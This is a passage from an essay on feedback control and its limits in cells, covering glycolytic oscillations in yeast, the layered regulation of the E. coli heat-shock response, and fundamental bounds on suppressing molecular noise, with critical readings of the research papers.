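| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.55 |
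| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1/2 | 5.4 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1/3 | infinite (oscillation) | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 2.3 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 3.6 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.41 |

A similar argument sets a minimum for how much ATP swings in response to a given swing in demand, which is what matters most to the cell. At some frequency, the swing in ATP must be at least q/(k + qg) times the swing in demand, which is 1/3 for k = 3 and g = 0. Integral feedback could eliminate the error after a lasting change in demand, but with these values ATP would still swing at least a third as much as demand for some faster change.

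Engineers call the trade-off in Bode's integral formula the waterbed effect. The formula leaves a loophole, because a controller can spread the amplification thinly over very high frequencies, where it does little harm. Autocatalysis closes the loophole, because the formula then takes a weighted form:

(2/π) ∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| · z/(z² + ω²) dω ≥ ln|(z + p)/(z − p)|

The left-hand side is a weighted average of ln|S|. Half of the total weight lies below z, and frequencies far above z have very little. (Chandra and colleagues print 1/π in front of the integral, but the weights would then add up to only a half, and their own model would violate the formula.) If k is low or q is high, z is small, and the cell must offset any suppression of disturbances with amplification within a narrow range of frequencies. With the model's fixed feedback, the two sides of the formula are equal at every stable h.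 A more elaborate controller could lower the peak, but only by suppressing disturbances less at other frequencies.

The limit forces some amplification, but not sustained oscillation. A peak of 1.55 would appear as a modest overshoot after a change in demand. Sustained oscillation begins only when selection, or an experimenter, pushes h to the edge of stability. The paper's abstract calls oscillations "an inevitable side effect", but the mathematics better fits the statement in its main text that cells can avoid them "at some expense".

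### How far the model reaches

The bound holds for any linear controller of PFK, but its value depends on z and p, which come from assumptions about q, a and k. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only limited quantitative predictive power for so small a model. They also assume that demand does not depend on the ATP level. If cells use less ATP when they have less, the lower consumption helps to steady the supply. According to the 2009 paper, this dependence on the ATP level changes p but not z.

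Real PFK and PK respond to more than ATP. In her doctoral thesis, *Limits and Tradeoffs in the Control of Autocatalytic Systems*, Chandra (2013) let the intermediate x inhibit PFK too. This relaxed the condition for stability but left z unchanged at k/q. Letting x activate PK acts like an increase in k, so it eases the limit itself until PK reaches its maximum rate. Fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, the product of PFK, may both inhibit PFK and activate PK.

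The original paper extends the model to nonlinear pathways of any length and to reversible reactions. Most added detail makes the trade-offs worse, but reversibility can make them milder or more severe depending on g. The theory still has many gaps for nonlinear controllers. A cell that could predict its own demand would not be bound by the limit, because the proof assumes no foresight.

Gehrmann, Gläßer and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness of glycolysis in yeast to internal and external noise*, reached a similar view from a full-scale model of the yeast pathway. Their results suggest that the oscillations are a side effect of a system optimised to hold ATP constant. Gross (2011), in *Untangling energy metabolism*, explains that their method examines a whole class of models with the same reaction network, instead of one set of measured rates, and identifies PFK as the centre of the oscillations.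 Inhibition of PFK by ATP steadies the supply but can start an oscillation when the energy input is high. The agreement between the full-scale model and the simpler one makes it less likely that the result depends on lumping all the intermediates into one pool. Both studies are theoretical, and both assume that the cell needs steady ATP.

### What the second feedback loop shows

Inhibition of PK does not affect the steady-state error, which is 1/(h − a) for any g. PK can process only what PFK supplies, so it cannot set the pathway's long-run rate. The inhibition helps because it acts quickly. When ATP falls, PK speeds up at once and produces ATP without first consuming any. In the table, raising g from 0 to 1 at h = 3 cuts the peak of S from 5.4 to 2.3.

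The loop also protects the pathway against changes in enzyme levels. If q = a = 1, the model is stable for every positive k as long as 0 < h − 1 < 2g. This would be useful because k depends on enzyme levels, which vary by chance from cell to cell. Chandra and colleagues report that most estimates of h and g satisfy the condition. They take the second loop as a sign that evolution accepted a more complex enzyme in exchange for robustness, and conclude more generally that complexity in biology is "primarily driven by robustness, not minimal functionality".

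If the model is right, the calculation shows that the loop has a benefit, but not that selection for this benefit produced or maintains the loop. ATP may inhibit PK for some other reason, such as saving sugar when energy is plentiful, with stability as a by-product. The estimates of h and g show only that the enzymes fall inside a stable region. A direct test would compare normal yeast with a strain in which ATP does not inhibit PK, in both steady and changing conditions. If the altered strain did worse only when supply or demand changed, selection for robustness would be a much better explanation. Chandra and colleagues propose using enzyme mutations to alter the feedbacks in a future experiment.

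### Looking for the rhythm in single cells

The model predicts the most unsteady behaviour when k is low, and Chandra and colleagues tried to create that condition. They grew yeast on ethanol, which lowers the levels of some glycolytic enzymes. In measurements with fluorescent tags, one enzyme in the middle of the chain was on average about 17% less abundant than in cells grown on glucose, and another was about 29% less abundant. They then abruptly switched the cells to glucose and cyanide, which blocks respiration and leaves glycolysis as the main source of ATP. Every three seconds they recorded the natural fluorescence of NADH, a molecule whose level rises and falls with the pathway's activity.

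Some of the cells fluctuated briefly, with a period close to the 36 seconds known from dense cultures. About 30% of the cells that had also been short of food beforehand did this. Cells grown on glucose did not fluctuate. No cell oscillated persistently, whatever the dose of glucose or cyanide, and heat shock and amino acid starvation did not change this.

These results agree with the model, but they do not isolate the effect of k. Cells grown on ethanol differ from cells grown on glucose in many ways besides k. The comparison cells had also been living on glucose all along, so they never experienced its sudden arrival, which alone might explain the difference.

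Experiments on extracts add some support. When yeast extract and glucose flow through a stirred tank, NADH is steady at low and high flow rates and oscillates at intermediate ones. Chandra reproduced this pattern by adding inflow and outflow to the two-variable model and setting k to 0.2, a low value that suits a dilute extract. *Reconstruction of a Self-sustaining System of Oscillating Glycolytic Reactions in Artificial Microreactors* lists the conditions under which extracts oscillate. The cells must first use up their glucose and switch to ethanol, then starve, and the extract must then receive sugar at a constant rate. Chandra and colleagues used the same switch to ethanol to lower k.

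The 2011 paper stated that nobody had seen spontaneous, sustained oscillations in isolated yeast cells, and took this as a sign that the intact cell is robust. A year later, Gustavsson and colleagues (2012) observed such oscillations in *Sustained glycolytic oscillations in individual isolated yeast cells*. They used focused laser beams to hold cells in place inside a tiny flow chamber. According to Chandra's thesis, about 40% of the cells kept oscillating when the flow rate and cyanide concentration were within certain ranges. In her own experiments, Chandra had used the fastest flow that would not dislodge the cells, which she accepts may have been too fast. Weber, Prokazov and colleagues (2012), in *Desynchronisation of Glycolytic Oscillations in Yeast Cell Populations*, found oscillations in individual cells of a related yeast, even in very sparse cultures.

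The rhythm does not require cyanide, which is hardly a natural condition. In *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, Dodd and Kralj (2017) tracked the acidity inside single cells, which rises and falls together with NADH. They let cells settle in a closed tube, held them in place under a gel and added only glucose. Acidity oscillated in up to 91% of cells that had spent about three hours in the tube. It did not oscillate in cells taken directly from a rapidly growing culture or from one that had long stopped growing.

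The model allows sustained oscillation in single cells whenever h passes the limit. But such oscillation counts against the claim that, with the second feedback loop, h and g keep the pathway stable at every k. If they did, no fall in enzyme levels could make a cell oscillate persistently. Either h and g lie outside the stable range in those cells, or something the model omits drives the oscillation.

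Acidity and mechanical confinement are good candidates for the missing part. *Allosteric regulation of phosphofructokinase controls the emergence of glycolytic oscillations*, a 2014 study of isolated cells, found that the onset of oscillation roughly follows the control that ATP and a related molecule exert on PFK, as the model would suggest. But Dodd and Kralj could drive NADH up and down by changing the acidity outside the cell, and they stopped the oscillations with drugs that block the pump that removes acid. In one experiment, cells in a drop of liquid hardly oscillated, while up to 35% of cells from the same batch oscillated when confined under a gel. The two-variable model does not include this confinement.

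Another omission is acetaldehyde, a product of glycolysis that leaks out of cells and synchronises them in dense cultures. It affects the supply of NAD⁺, which an early part of the pathway uses and later reactions regenerate, forming a second autocatalytic loop. Chandra built larger models with both loops, in which sparse cells oscillate only when the surrounding liquid carries acetaldehyde away at an intermediate rate, much as Gustavsson and colleagues had found. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because she searched for parameter values that produced part of the desired behaviour. In these models, diverting more material into glycerol stabilised the pathway but reduced ATP, which would be another trade-off between robustness and efficiency.

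### Does the oscillation itself save energy?

Richter and Ross developed a rival explanation in 1981, in which glycolysis wastes less free energy when it oscillates than when it runs steadily. Free energy is the part of the energy in food that a cell can use to do work. Supporters also point to a higher average ratio of ATP to ADP, the molecule left when ATP gives up a phosphate group. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* treats this advantage as established but notes that researchers still debate where the oscillations come from. If this explanation is correct, oscillation would be a feature that selection favoured rather than a drawback that cells tolerate to keep ATP steady.

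A higher average is not enough to make that case. Even a temporary shortage of ATP can kill a cell, so a supply with a higher average but deeper troughs may be worse overall. The account also fits poorly with when cells oscillate. Dodd and Kralj found the rhythm mainly in cells switching between metabolic states, but if it saved useful amounts of energy, we would expect it in cells growing fast on sugar, where glycolytic flux is highest.

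They also found that cells which oscillated for longer took longer to produce their first bud, the start of a new daughter cell (correlation 0.61). This is some evidence against the oscillations being beneficial, but they did not show that the oscillations caused the delay. Cells in poorer condition might both oscillate longer and bud later.

The rhythm could have begun as a side effect and later become useful. Gross mentions signalling between cells as one possible use, because oscillation indicates that a cell is well supplied with energy. *The return of metabolism* notes that heart cells and the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas show glycolytic oscillations too, and a rhythm that is useless in yeast may have a function in those cells. However, the 2009 paper cites evidence that the rhythm disturbs the electrical activity of heart muscle cells and may contribute to an irregular heartbeat.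 For yeast, the side-effect explanation is better supported at present, mainly because it also explains when the oscillations appear.

### Cells that fail to start

Spending ATP first carries another risk that an analysis of small disturbances cannot detect. When a starved yeast cell suddenly gets plenty of glucose, the early enzymes may use up ATP and phosphate faster than the later ones can restore them. *Lost in transition* (van Heerden, Wortel and colleagues, 2014) showed that some cells never recover. In those cells, fructose 1,6-bisphosphate piles up, ATP stays low and growth stops. The paper attributes the imbalance largely to the basic design of glycolysis and calls it a "generic risk".

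They began with a yeast mutant that lacks the first enzyme for making trehalose, a storage sugar. Biologists had long known that this mutant cannot grow on glucose but disagreed about why. In a detailed model of glycolysis, the same enzymes and rates led to either normal operation or a stalled state, depending on the starting concentrations. The model implied that a few mutant cells should operate normally. About one in a thousand did, and the difference was not genetic. More surprisingly, about 7% of normal cells entered the stalled state.

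*Fatal attraction in glycolysis* (2014), the group's own summary, explains how trehalose helps. Briefly after glucose arrives, cells divert up to 28% of the incoming sugar into making trehalose, then break it down again. This cycle wastes ATP for no net chemical gain, but it draws material away from the early steps, produces an intermediate that inhibits the first enzyme in the chain, and releases the phosphate that the later steps need. The early and late steps can then come into balance.

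The two-variable model contains a crude version of this threshold. Besides the normal steady state, it has an unstable one at a lower ATP level, about half the normal level when a = 1 and h = 3. If ATP drops well below this lower level and few intermediates are left, production falls faster than feedback can restore it. However, the model does not include phosphate, so it cannot represent the stalled state that Van Heerden and colleagues found.

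They speculate that the 7% failure rate reflects a trade-off. Cells could avoid the risk by running the trehalose cycle all the time, but they would make less ATP from their sugar and process it more slowly. By a rough calculation, losing 7% of cells at each sudden arrival of glucose sets a lineage back as much as growing 1% more slowly for about ten generations. If permanent protection slowed growth by 1%, accepting the losses would be the better strategy only if such arrivals were more than about ten generations apart. The group doesn't report how much protection actually slows growth, so the 7% could be a worthwhile trade-off or simply the lowest failure rate the available enzymes allow.

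## The heat-shock response: what each layer of control adds

Permanent protection from heat would use resources that *E. coli* could put to other uses, a trade-off like the one yeast faces in a sudden flood of glucose. A protein works only when it is folded into the right shape, and a sudden rise in temperature unfolds many proteins within seconds. Unfolded proteins also tend to clump together, which can kill the cell. Heat-shock proteins limit the damage. Some, called chaperones, help other proteins refold, while others, called proteases, break down the damaged ones.

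According to El-Samad and colleagues, heat-shock proteins make up about 2% of the cell's protein at 30 °C and 20–25% at 46 °C, close to the highest temperature at which *E. coli* can grow. A cell that always carried the larger amount would be ready for any heat, but at 30 °C about a fifth of its protein would be largely unneeded. The evidence on how much this would harm the cell is mixed. Lim, Miyazaki and colleagues (2013), in *Heat Shock Transcription Factor σ32 Co-opts the Signal Recognition Particle*, cite findings that overproducing heat-shock proteins harms growth, whereas *Anti-Sigma Factors in E. coli* reports that extra DnaK, one of the main chaperones, does not. Both may be right, since the gene for DnaK is only one of some 50 to 100 that the full response switches on.

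### Three controls on one protein

RNA polymerase needs a detachable part called a sigma factor to find the start of a gene. The sigma factor σ32 directs the polymerase to the heat-shock genes. An unstressed cell has only about 20 to 50 molecules of σ32 but thousands of chaperones, so a small change in σ32 has a large effect. *E. coli* controls how fast it makes σ32, how much of it is free to act and how long it lasts.

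The control on synthesis is feedforward. At low temperatures, the messenger RNA for σ32 folds back on itself and blocks the site where ribosomes start translation. Heat melts this fold, so synthesis speeds up whether or not any proteins have unfolded yet.

A feedback loop known as sequestration controls the activity of σ32. Free DnaK binds σ32 and keeps it away from RNA polymerase. When unfolded proteins accumulate, they occupy the DnaK, which leaves σ32 free to switch on the heat-shock genes. The newly made chaperones refold the damaged proteins, and DnaK is then free to bind σ32 again.

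A second feedback loop controls how long σ32 lasts. During steady growth, the protease FtsH destroys half of the σ32 in about a minute. FtsH seems to need DnaK for this, so σ32 lasts longer while DnaK is bound to unfolded proteins. σ32 also switches on the gene for FtsH, so a strong response produces more FtsH, which shortens the response.

After a jump in temperature, σ32 rises 15- to 20-fold within about five minutes, then falls over the next 20 to 30 minutes to a new steady level. *Revival of the Escherichia coli heat shock response after two decades* (Miwa and Taguchi, 2025) describes a faster fall, with σ32 back at its original level about ten minutes after the heat begins.

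A rough calculation shows why the peak needs both faster synthesis and slower degradation. With a half-life of one minute, the cell has to replace about 69% of its σ32 every minute. If synthesis became five times faster, as in one of El-Samad's simulations, and degradation did not change, the level could rise at most fivefold. If degradation stopped for five minutes and synthesis did not change, the level would rise about 4.5-fold. Both changes together would raise it about 18-fold.

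### Adding the layers one at a time

A melting messenger RNA would be enough to produce more chaperones in the heat, so the feedback loops need another explanation. El-Samad's group built a model in which DnaK represents all the chaperones. It has 31 equations, 11 for quantities that change slowly and 20 for binding reactions that settle almost at once. They took some of the 27 rate constants from the literature and tuned the rest until the model reproduced measurements from normal and mutant cells. They then stripped the circuit down and put the controls back one by one. Each version had the same levels of σ32, chaperones and unfolded proteins at low temperature, so any differences after a heat shock came from the circuit's design.

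With feedforward alone, the simulated cell refolded its proteins acceptably. But any change in the rate of chaperone synthesis changed the number of chaperones in proportion, and at high temperature the cell made far more of them than it needed. Adding sequestration, in which idle chaperones bind σ32 and so shut down the production of more chaperones, largely solved both problems. The number of chaperones at high temperature fell sharply, while the number of folded proteins stayed about the same.

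Regulated degradation of σ32 then made recovery faster and reduced random variation. In simulations that included chance events, cells averaged about 8,950 DnaK molecules with or without this regulation, but regulation reduced the standard deviation from 2,700 to 1,500.

In El-Samad and colleagues' full model, the temperature sensor improves the heat-shock response even though the feedback loops already respond to heat through unfolded proteins. When they disabled the sensor, σ32 rose less, the cell made too few chaperones, and refolding was slightly delayed and incomplete. Slower degradation of σ32 could make up the shortage, but the cell would then carry surplus chaperones at low temperature.

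The delay is harder to remove, since feedback can begin only after proteins have unfolded. One remedy is to make and destroy σ32 faster. In the simplest model, σ32 is made at a rate r and each molecule has a chance d of being destroyed per minute, so its level approaches the steady value r/d at the rate d. Doubling both r and d leaves the steady level unchanged and doubles the speed, but the cell must then make and destroy twice as much σ32 per minute, even when there is no heat. The temperature sensor gives a fast response with less of this turnover. The group reports that experiments by Takashi Yura partly confirmed what happens without feedforward, but cites only a personal communication.

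### Virtual mutants with the same output

In *Module-Based Analysis of Robustness Tradeoffs in the Heat Shock Response System* (2006), Kurata, El-Samad and colleagues extended the comparison from one set of rate constants to many. They removed controls from the model and readjusted the remaining rates so that each "virtual mutant" still worked. Laboratory mutants rarely allow this comparison, because deleting a gene leaves every other rate unchanged.

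The designs were judged by three measures. Yield is the fraction of the cell's proteins that are folded. Efficiency is the fraction of DnaK that is bound to unfolded proteins. Response time is how long the cell takes after a heat shock to restore 90% of its folded proteins. In the main search, every design had to reach a yield above 0.9 and an efficiency above 0.85 at both low and high temperature. The table also gives sensitivity, here the percentage change in DnaK when its transcription rate changes by 1%.

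| Controls in the model | Response time | Sensitivity | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | About 80 minutes | 1 | Only one tested combination of rates met the requirements |
| Sequestration only | Short if σ32 is abundant, long if it is scarce | Small | Stronger sequestration lowers the yield |
| Sequestration and degradation | Much shorter when σ32 is scarce | Slightly higher than with sequestration only | The cell constantly makes and destroys σ32 |
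| All three | Shortest when σ32 is scarce | No further reduction | The same constant turnover |

The 80 minutes overstates what feedback contributes to speed. In the feedforward-only mutant, FtsH does not degrade σ32, and the cell keeps the level of σ32 down by transcribing its gene at a fortieth of the normal rate. The level therefore climbs slowly after a heat shock. Part of the delay comes from this slow turnover rather than from the lack of feedback. A fairer comparison would include a feedforward-only circuit that destroys σ32 quickly at a constant rate.

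The definition of efficiency also affects the results. It counts every unoccupied chaperone as waste, although a reserve of free chaperones would protect a cell in the first minutes of a heat shock. A design that hedged by keeping such a reserve would fail the efficiency requirement and drop out of the search.

Within these limits, the study found a trade-off between sensitivity and yield. When σ32 binds DnaK more tightly, sensitivity falls several-fold, but yield also falls slightly because the cell makes fewer chaperones. Feedforward does not reduce sensitivity, but it widens the range of rates at which the circuit meets both requirements.

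### Other designs that would work

The benefit of regulated degradation depends on how much σ32 the cell has. When σ32 is scarce, regulated degradation makes the response much faster and the number of chaperones steadier. When σ32 is abundant, a circuit with only sequestration and feedforward responds about as fast and keeps the number of chaperones almost as steady, because the cell already has enough σ32 and only needs to release it. This alternative uses more resources, since the cell has to make the extra σ32 and with it more chaperones.

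*Proteus mirabilis*, a close relative of *E. coli*, uses this design, with sequestration and feedforward but no regulated degradation. As the model predicts, its σ32 level is high at 30 °C and changes little in the heat. *E. coli* does something similar to respond to damage in its outer compartment, the periplasm. Each cell has about 5,000 molecules of another sigma factor, σE, and a membrane protein holds them inactive until the cell needs them.

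These cases count against the 2005 paper's claim that the circuit's complexity is "a necessary outcome" of requirements such as speed and robustness. *P. mirabilis* is a counterexample for the degradation loop. Kurata's group concluded more modestly that evolution may have led *E. coli* to "one of many robustly functional solutions". More distant species differ further. *DnaK Chaperone-Mediated Control of Activity of a ς32 Homolog (RpoH)* (Nakahigashi, Yanagi and Yura, 2001) found that in *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, heat raises the synthesis of the equivalent factor through transcription, and that DnaK's control of its activity plays the major part in the response.

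There is better evidence that sequestration is more than a historical accident. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Modeling the Heat-Shock Response* (Ranawade, Sharma and Levine, 2022) describes a version of it in every organism reviewed, from bacteria to plants and mammals, but regulated degradation of the controlling factor only in bacteria. Yeast, plants and animals switch on their heat-shock genes with heat-shock factor, which chaperones restrain. *E. coli* has no relative of this protein, yet its chaperones restrain σ32 in much the same way. The loop has therefore probably evolved more than once, which is better evidence of an advantage than any simulation of a single species. It may also be easy to evolve, because chaperones bind many different proteins.

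### How close the circuit comes to the best compromise

If several designs work, one can still ask whether *E. coli* has tuned its own design well. El Samad, Khammash and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Performance of the Heat-Shock Gene Regulatory Network*, treated this as a problem with two costs, unfolded proteins (x₁) and chaperones (x₂). For each value of a weight α, they looked for the rate constants that minimise

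∫₀ᵀ x₁² dt + α ∫₀ᵀ x₂² dt.

A large α penalizes chaperones more heavily, so the best circuit makes fewer of them and leaves more protein unfolded. Varying α traces out a curve of Pareto-optimal designs, in which neither the amount of chaperone nor the amount of unfolded protein can be reduced without increasing the other. The model of the normal cell lay close to this curve, while most randomly chosen sets of rate constants lay far from it.

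This result is weaker evidence of fine tuning than it first appears. Most random sets of rate constants would produce a poor heat-shock response, so beating them shows only that the circuit works. The researchers also judged closeness to the curve from a plot and did not quantify how much better the optimum would be. A point near the curve is near-optimal for some value of α, but that value may not be the right one for *E. coli*. The right value depends on how often the cell is exposed to heat and how much extra protein slows its growth, and the model includes neither factor.

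The two costs also leave out the resources used to constantly make and destroy σ32. The researchers planned to add such costs and to compute the curves for circuits without FtsH or without feedforward. Those curves would be more informative than the random sets because they would show how the normal circuit compares with simpler ones that had also been tuned as well as possible.

### What living mutants showed

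Experiments on mutants support part of the account. In the 2006 model, σ32 rises explosively without FtsH, and only sequestration keeps chaperones from reaching dangerous levels. Lim and colleagues measured about 30 times the normal amount of σ32 in cells without FtsH, but its activity, judged from the output of a heat-shock gene, was only three times normal, so sequestration had absorbed most of the increase. This agreement is only a limited test, because data on cells without FtsH existed before the models did. A stricter test comes from a mutant σ32 that largely escapes control by chaperones. Cells with this version survive only if they have FtsH, so cells seem to need at least one of the two feedback loops.

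Other results did not fit the models. Yura, Guisbert and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of σ32 mutants defective in chaperone-mediated feedback control reveals unexpected complexity*, found that single changes in σ32 could make it resistant to both DnaK and a second chaperone, GroEL. Mutations in the same small region also protected σ32 from degradation. In the test tube, however, chaperones inhibited the mutant protein and FtsH degraded it, as they did normal σ32. Both the test-tube experiments and the models therefore lacked something present in the living cell.

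Lim's group looked for it by inserting DNA at random places in the genome and selecting cells in which extra DnaK no longer restrained σ32. One insertion had reduced the supply of FtsY, a protein that helps deliver newly made proteins to the cell's inner membrane. The delivery machinery also carried σ32 to the membrane. It bound the mutant σ32 only weakly, and much less of the mutant protein reached the membrane.

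To test whether location was the cause, the researchers attached σ32 permanently to the membrane with a piece of a viral protein:

| Cell | σ32 activity, normal cell = 1 | With σ32 attached to the membrane |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant σ32 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Reduced FtsY | 7.7 | 0.7 |

The attachment also corrected the cells' slow growth. This is good evidence that the excess σ32 activity was itself harmful, and not just a response to a build-up of unfolded proteins.

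The discovery means that sequestration and degradation are not fully independent layers of control. A modeller can delete either one and keep the other, but in the cell both depend on the same delivery step, and one mutation can disable both. The step may also act as another sensor. Lim's group suggest that when the delivery machinery is overloaded, more σ32 stays away from the membrane and escapes control, so the response starts before many unfolded proteins have accumulated.

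In 2023 Miwa and Taguchi found that IbpA, a small heat-shock protein, blocks translation of the messenger RNA for σ32. Extra IbpA cuts translation by about half, and removing it raises translation to 1.5 times the normal level. During heat shock, IbpA sticks to clumps of damaged protein and releases the messenger RNA. When DnaK breaks up the clumps, IbpA is free to block translation again. Synthesis of σ32 is therefore partly under feedback control, although the models treat it as pure feedforward.

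The models had reproduced the main measurements without either mechanism. Ranawade and colleagues warn that a model with too many adjustable constants for the available data can fit those data even if it is completely wrong. The heat-shock models are not that wrong, since experiments directly support their main loops, but a model can fit well and still assign a benefit to the wrong layer. For example, Miwa and Taguchi propose that the early fall in σ32 after its peak depends on IbpA and only the later fall on degradation, whereas earlier work had attributed the whole fall to degradation.

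### From a benefit in a model to a cause in evolution

Kurata's group think the layers are more likely to be solutions to specific needs than "evolutionary accidents". The simulations make this plausible, but they start from a circuit in which everything else is already in place. For example, the noise that regulated degradation suppresses is large only because σ32 is scarce, and σ32 is scarce largely because FtsH destroys it so fast. The regulation may therefore correct a problem that rapid degradation created. Kurata's group describe such a history, in which FtsH was at first outside σ32's control and a mutation later linked the two, but they offer it only as a possibility.

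A layer may also exist for a reason that the model omits. FtsH removes faulty proteins from the inner membrane as well as degrading σ32. Heat could increase the need for this removal, and that alone might explain why σ32 switches on the gene for FtsH. The faster and steadier response would then be a by-product. IbpA also has a second function, which is to protect damaged proteins directly. *The Small Ones Matter* reports that deleting the genes for IbpA and its partner IbpB does not affect growth in mild conditions but lowers survival in long, harsh stress. This pattern fits a hedge that burdens the cell little, but the deletion removes both of IbpA's functions, so it cannot show whether IbpA's control of σ32 matters for survival.

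El-Samad's group supply the missing evolutionary premise by arguing that competitors will displace any organism with an uncorrected weakness to frequent disturbances. It is an open question whether *E. coli* experiences heat shocks often enough for this argument to apply. A mammal's gut stays at nearly the same temperature, so the important disturbances may be the move into a new host or other stresses that unfold proteins.

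The temperature sensor is the easiest layer to test in isolation, because it is a fold in a single messenger RNA. Researchers could alter the fold so that heat no longer melts it, adjust the gene's transcription to keep σ32 normal at 30 °C, and let the altered cells compete with normal ones. If the altered cells lost only when the temperature kept changing, that would suggest that selection maintains the sensor because it speeds up the response. If they also lost at a constant 42 °C, the sensor's effect on the steady supply of chaperones would matter too.

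## Suppressing molecular noise: the limits and the price

An unstressed *E. coli* cell has so few molecules of σ32 that chance events among them affect the whole heat-shock response. In El-Samad's simulations without regulated degradation, the standard deviation of DnaK was about 30% of its average. If cells made and lost DnaK molecules singly and independently, the standard deviation would be about 1% of the average, so most of the variation must start with scarcer molecules upstream. Feedback can reduce this variation, but only to a limited extent, because it also works through molecules that appear at random moments.

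### What a controller can know

Suppose a cell makes a protein at a constant average rate and each molecule lasts for an average time τ. Because molecules are made and lost at random, their number fluctuates, with a variance equal to its mean (a Poisson distribution). A protein with an average of 100 molecules has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the mean. With an average of 10,000 molecules, the standard deviation is 100, or 1% of the mean. The ratio of variance to mean, called the Fano factor F, is 1 without control, but feedback can lower it.

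A cell usually has to estimate the number of one molecule, X₁, indirectly, from the production of another, X₂. For example, X₁ might be a messenger RNA and X₂ the protein that ribosomes build from it. In *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010) compare this to judging the strength of a weak light by counting photons. A longer count gives a better average, but the light may change during the count.

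A rough calculation shows how slowly noise falls as signalling increases. Let N be the average number of X₁ molecules and B the number of X₂ molecules that each X₁ produces during a time τ. A controller that counts for a fraction t of τ collects NBt signals, and random error in the count gives its estimate of X₁ a variance of about N/(Bt). Births and deaths change the number of X₁ molecules during the count, which adds a variance of roughly Nt. The sum is smallest when t = 1/√B, where it equals 2N/√B. The variance therefore falls only as the inverse square root of the signalling rate, and the standard deviation as the inverse fourth root.

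### The fourth-root law

Lestas and colleagues proved that no control network can beat this scaling. They replaced the network with a "control demon", a hypothetical controller that has a record of when every X₂ molecule appeared and can set the production rate of X₁ in any way. The proof assumes that X₁ molecules decay at random with a fixed average lifetime, that the cell makes X₂ at a rate proportional to the number of X₁ molecules, and that the demon's only information about X₁ comes from the times at which X₂ molecules appear. It also treats the number of X₁ molecules as varying continuously.

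The argument has two parts. If the births of X₂ carry information about X₁ at a rate of at most C, even the best controller will misjudge X₁ by some margin, and it cannot correct an error it does not detect. This gives

F ≥ 1/(1 + Cτ).

But C itself depends on how much X₁ fluctuates. When X₁ is nearly constant, the rate of making X₂ hardly changes either, so its births carry little information. In terms of F, Cτ can be at most BF. Putting this into the first inequality gives F + BF² ≥ 1, and therefore

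F ≥ 2/(1 + √(1 + 4B)).

To make the standard deviation ten times smaller, F must fall to 0.01, which requires B = 9,900. A component with an average of 100 molecules would then need about a million signalling events during the lifetime of one molecule. Halving the standard deviation requires a B of only 12. Halving it again requires a B of 240, and each further halving multiplies the required B by about 16.

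Hinczewski and Thirumalai (2016), in *Noise control in gene regulatory networks with negative feedback*, asked how closely a real circuit could approach the bound. They treated the feedback loop as a noise filter and found that the best linear filter gives F = 2/(1 + √(1 + B)). When the fluctuations follow a bell curve, as they roughly do above about ten molecules, no nonlinear filter does better, so the circuit cannot reach the bound.

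| Signals per X₁ molecule (B) | Lower bound on standard deviation (uncontrolled = 1) | Best linear filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A circuit made of ordinary biological parts can filter noise almost optimally. Hinczewski and Thirumalai modelled an engineered yeast gene whose protein represses its own transcription, and found that the right dose of a drug that binds the protein would bring the circuit close to the optimum. This is a prediction from fitted rates, not a measurement of the noise.

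Most complications make noise harder to suppress. If X₂ molecules appear in bursts, each burst counts as a single signal. Each step in a signaling chain loses information, and a five-step chain needs at least 25 times as many events in total as a single step. Parallel pathways help only as far as they raise the total number of signals. A real controller also takes time to act. In a simple model without the demon, direct inhibition of X₁ by X₂ can come close to the limit, but only if X₂ is very short-lived and the feedback is so strong that a small delay would make the system unstable.

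The fourth-root limit depends on X₂ production being proportional to X₁. If a second demon could translate the history of X₁ into any pattern of signals, the limit would loosen to a kind of square-root law. Gene regulation is not that flexible, because genes saturate when fully on and leak when off. Lestas and colleagues recovered the fourth root for response curves of this shape. Parag and Vinnicombe caution that the bounds are not absolute. *Fundamental limits and achievable performance in biomolecular control* extends the approach to controllers that change how fast a molecule is destroyed as well as how fast it is made.

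A cell can also lower the noise before any feedback acts. Weidemann, Holehouse and colleagues (2023), in *The minimal intrinsic stochasticity of constitutively expressed eukaryotic genes is sub-Poissonian*, found that several cell-division genes in fission yeast have messenger RNA variances well below the mean. They attribute this to transcription and degradation each taking several steps. The total time for several random steps varies less, relative to its average, than the time for one, so transcription and degradation become more regular. This does not contradict the fourth-root law, which assumes that each happens in a single step.

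### Plasmids, where precision matters

The best test cases are plasmids, small DNA molecules that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many have no machinery for distributing copies at cell division, so a daughter cell can end up with none. If each copy goes to either daughter at random, a cell with 20 copies produces a plasmid-free daughter in about two divisions per million, and a cell with 5 copies does in 6% of divisions. If one cell in a hundred dropped to 5 copies while the rest had 20, the low-copy cells would cause over 300 times as many losses as all the others. Extra copies would reduce these losses, but they burden the host.

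Lestas and colleagues reasoned that a plasmid under such pressure should send its control signals as fast as possible and through as few steps as possible. The plasmid ColE1 fits this description. It makes about ten copies per second, or tens of thousands per cell cycle, of a short-lived RNA that blocks replication. Because the RNA acts directly, the circuit avoids the information loss that translation would cause. Many unrelated plasmids use similar inhibitors. Others, such as P1 and F, have repeated DNA sequences that bind to one another and prevent replication when copies are plentiful, which partly removes the need for a separate signal.

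Fast, direct control appears repeatedly in unrelated plasmids, which is good evidence that selection favoured it. It is less clear how precise this control is. *Plasmid co-infection* says copy numbers generally cluster in a narrow bell curve, but also cites recent evidence of standard deviations as large as the mean. Under the theorem, precise control requires a high signalling rate, but a high rate does not guarantee precision.

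### Shifting the noise elsewhere

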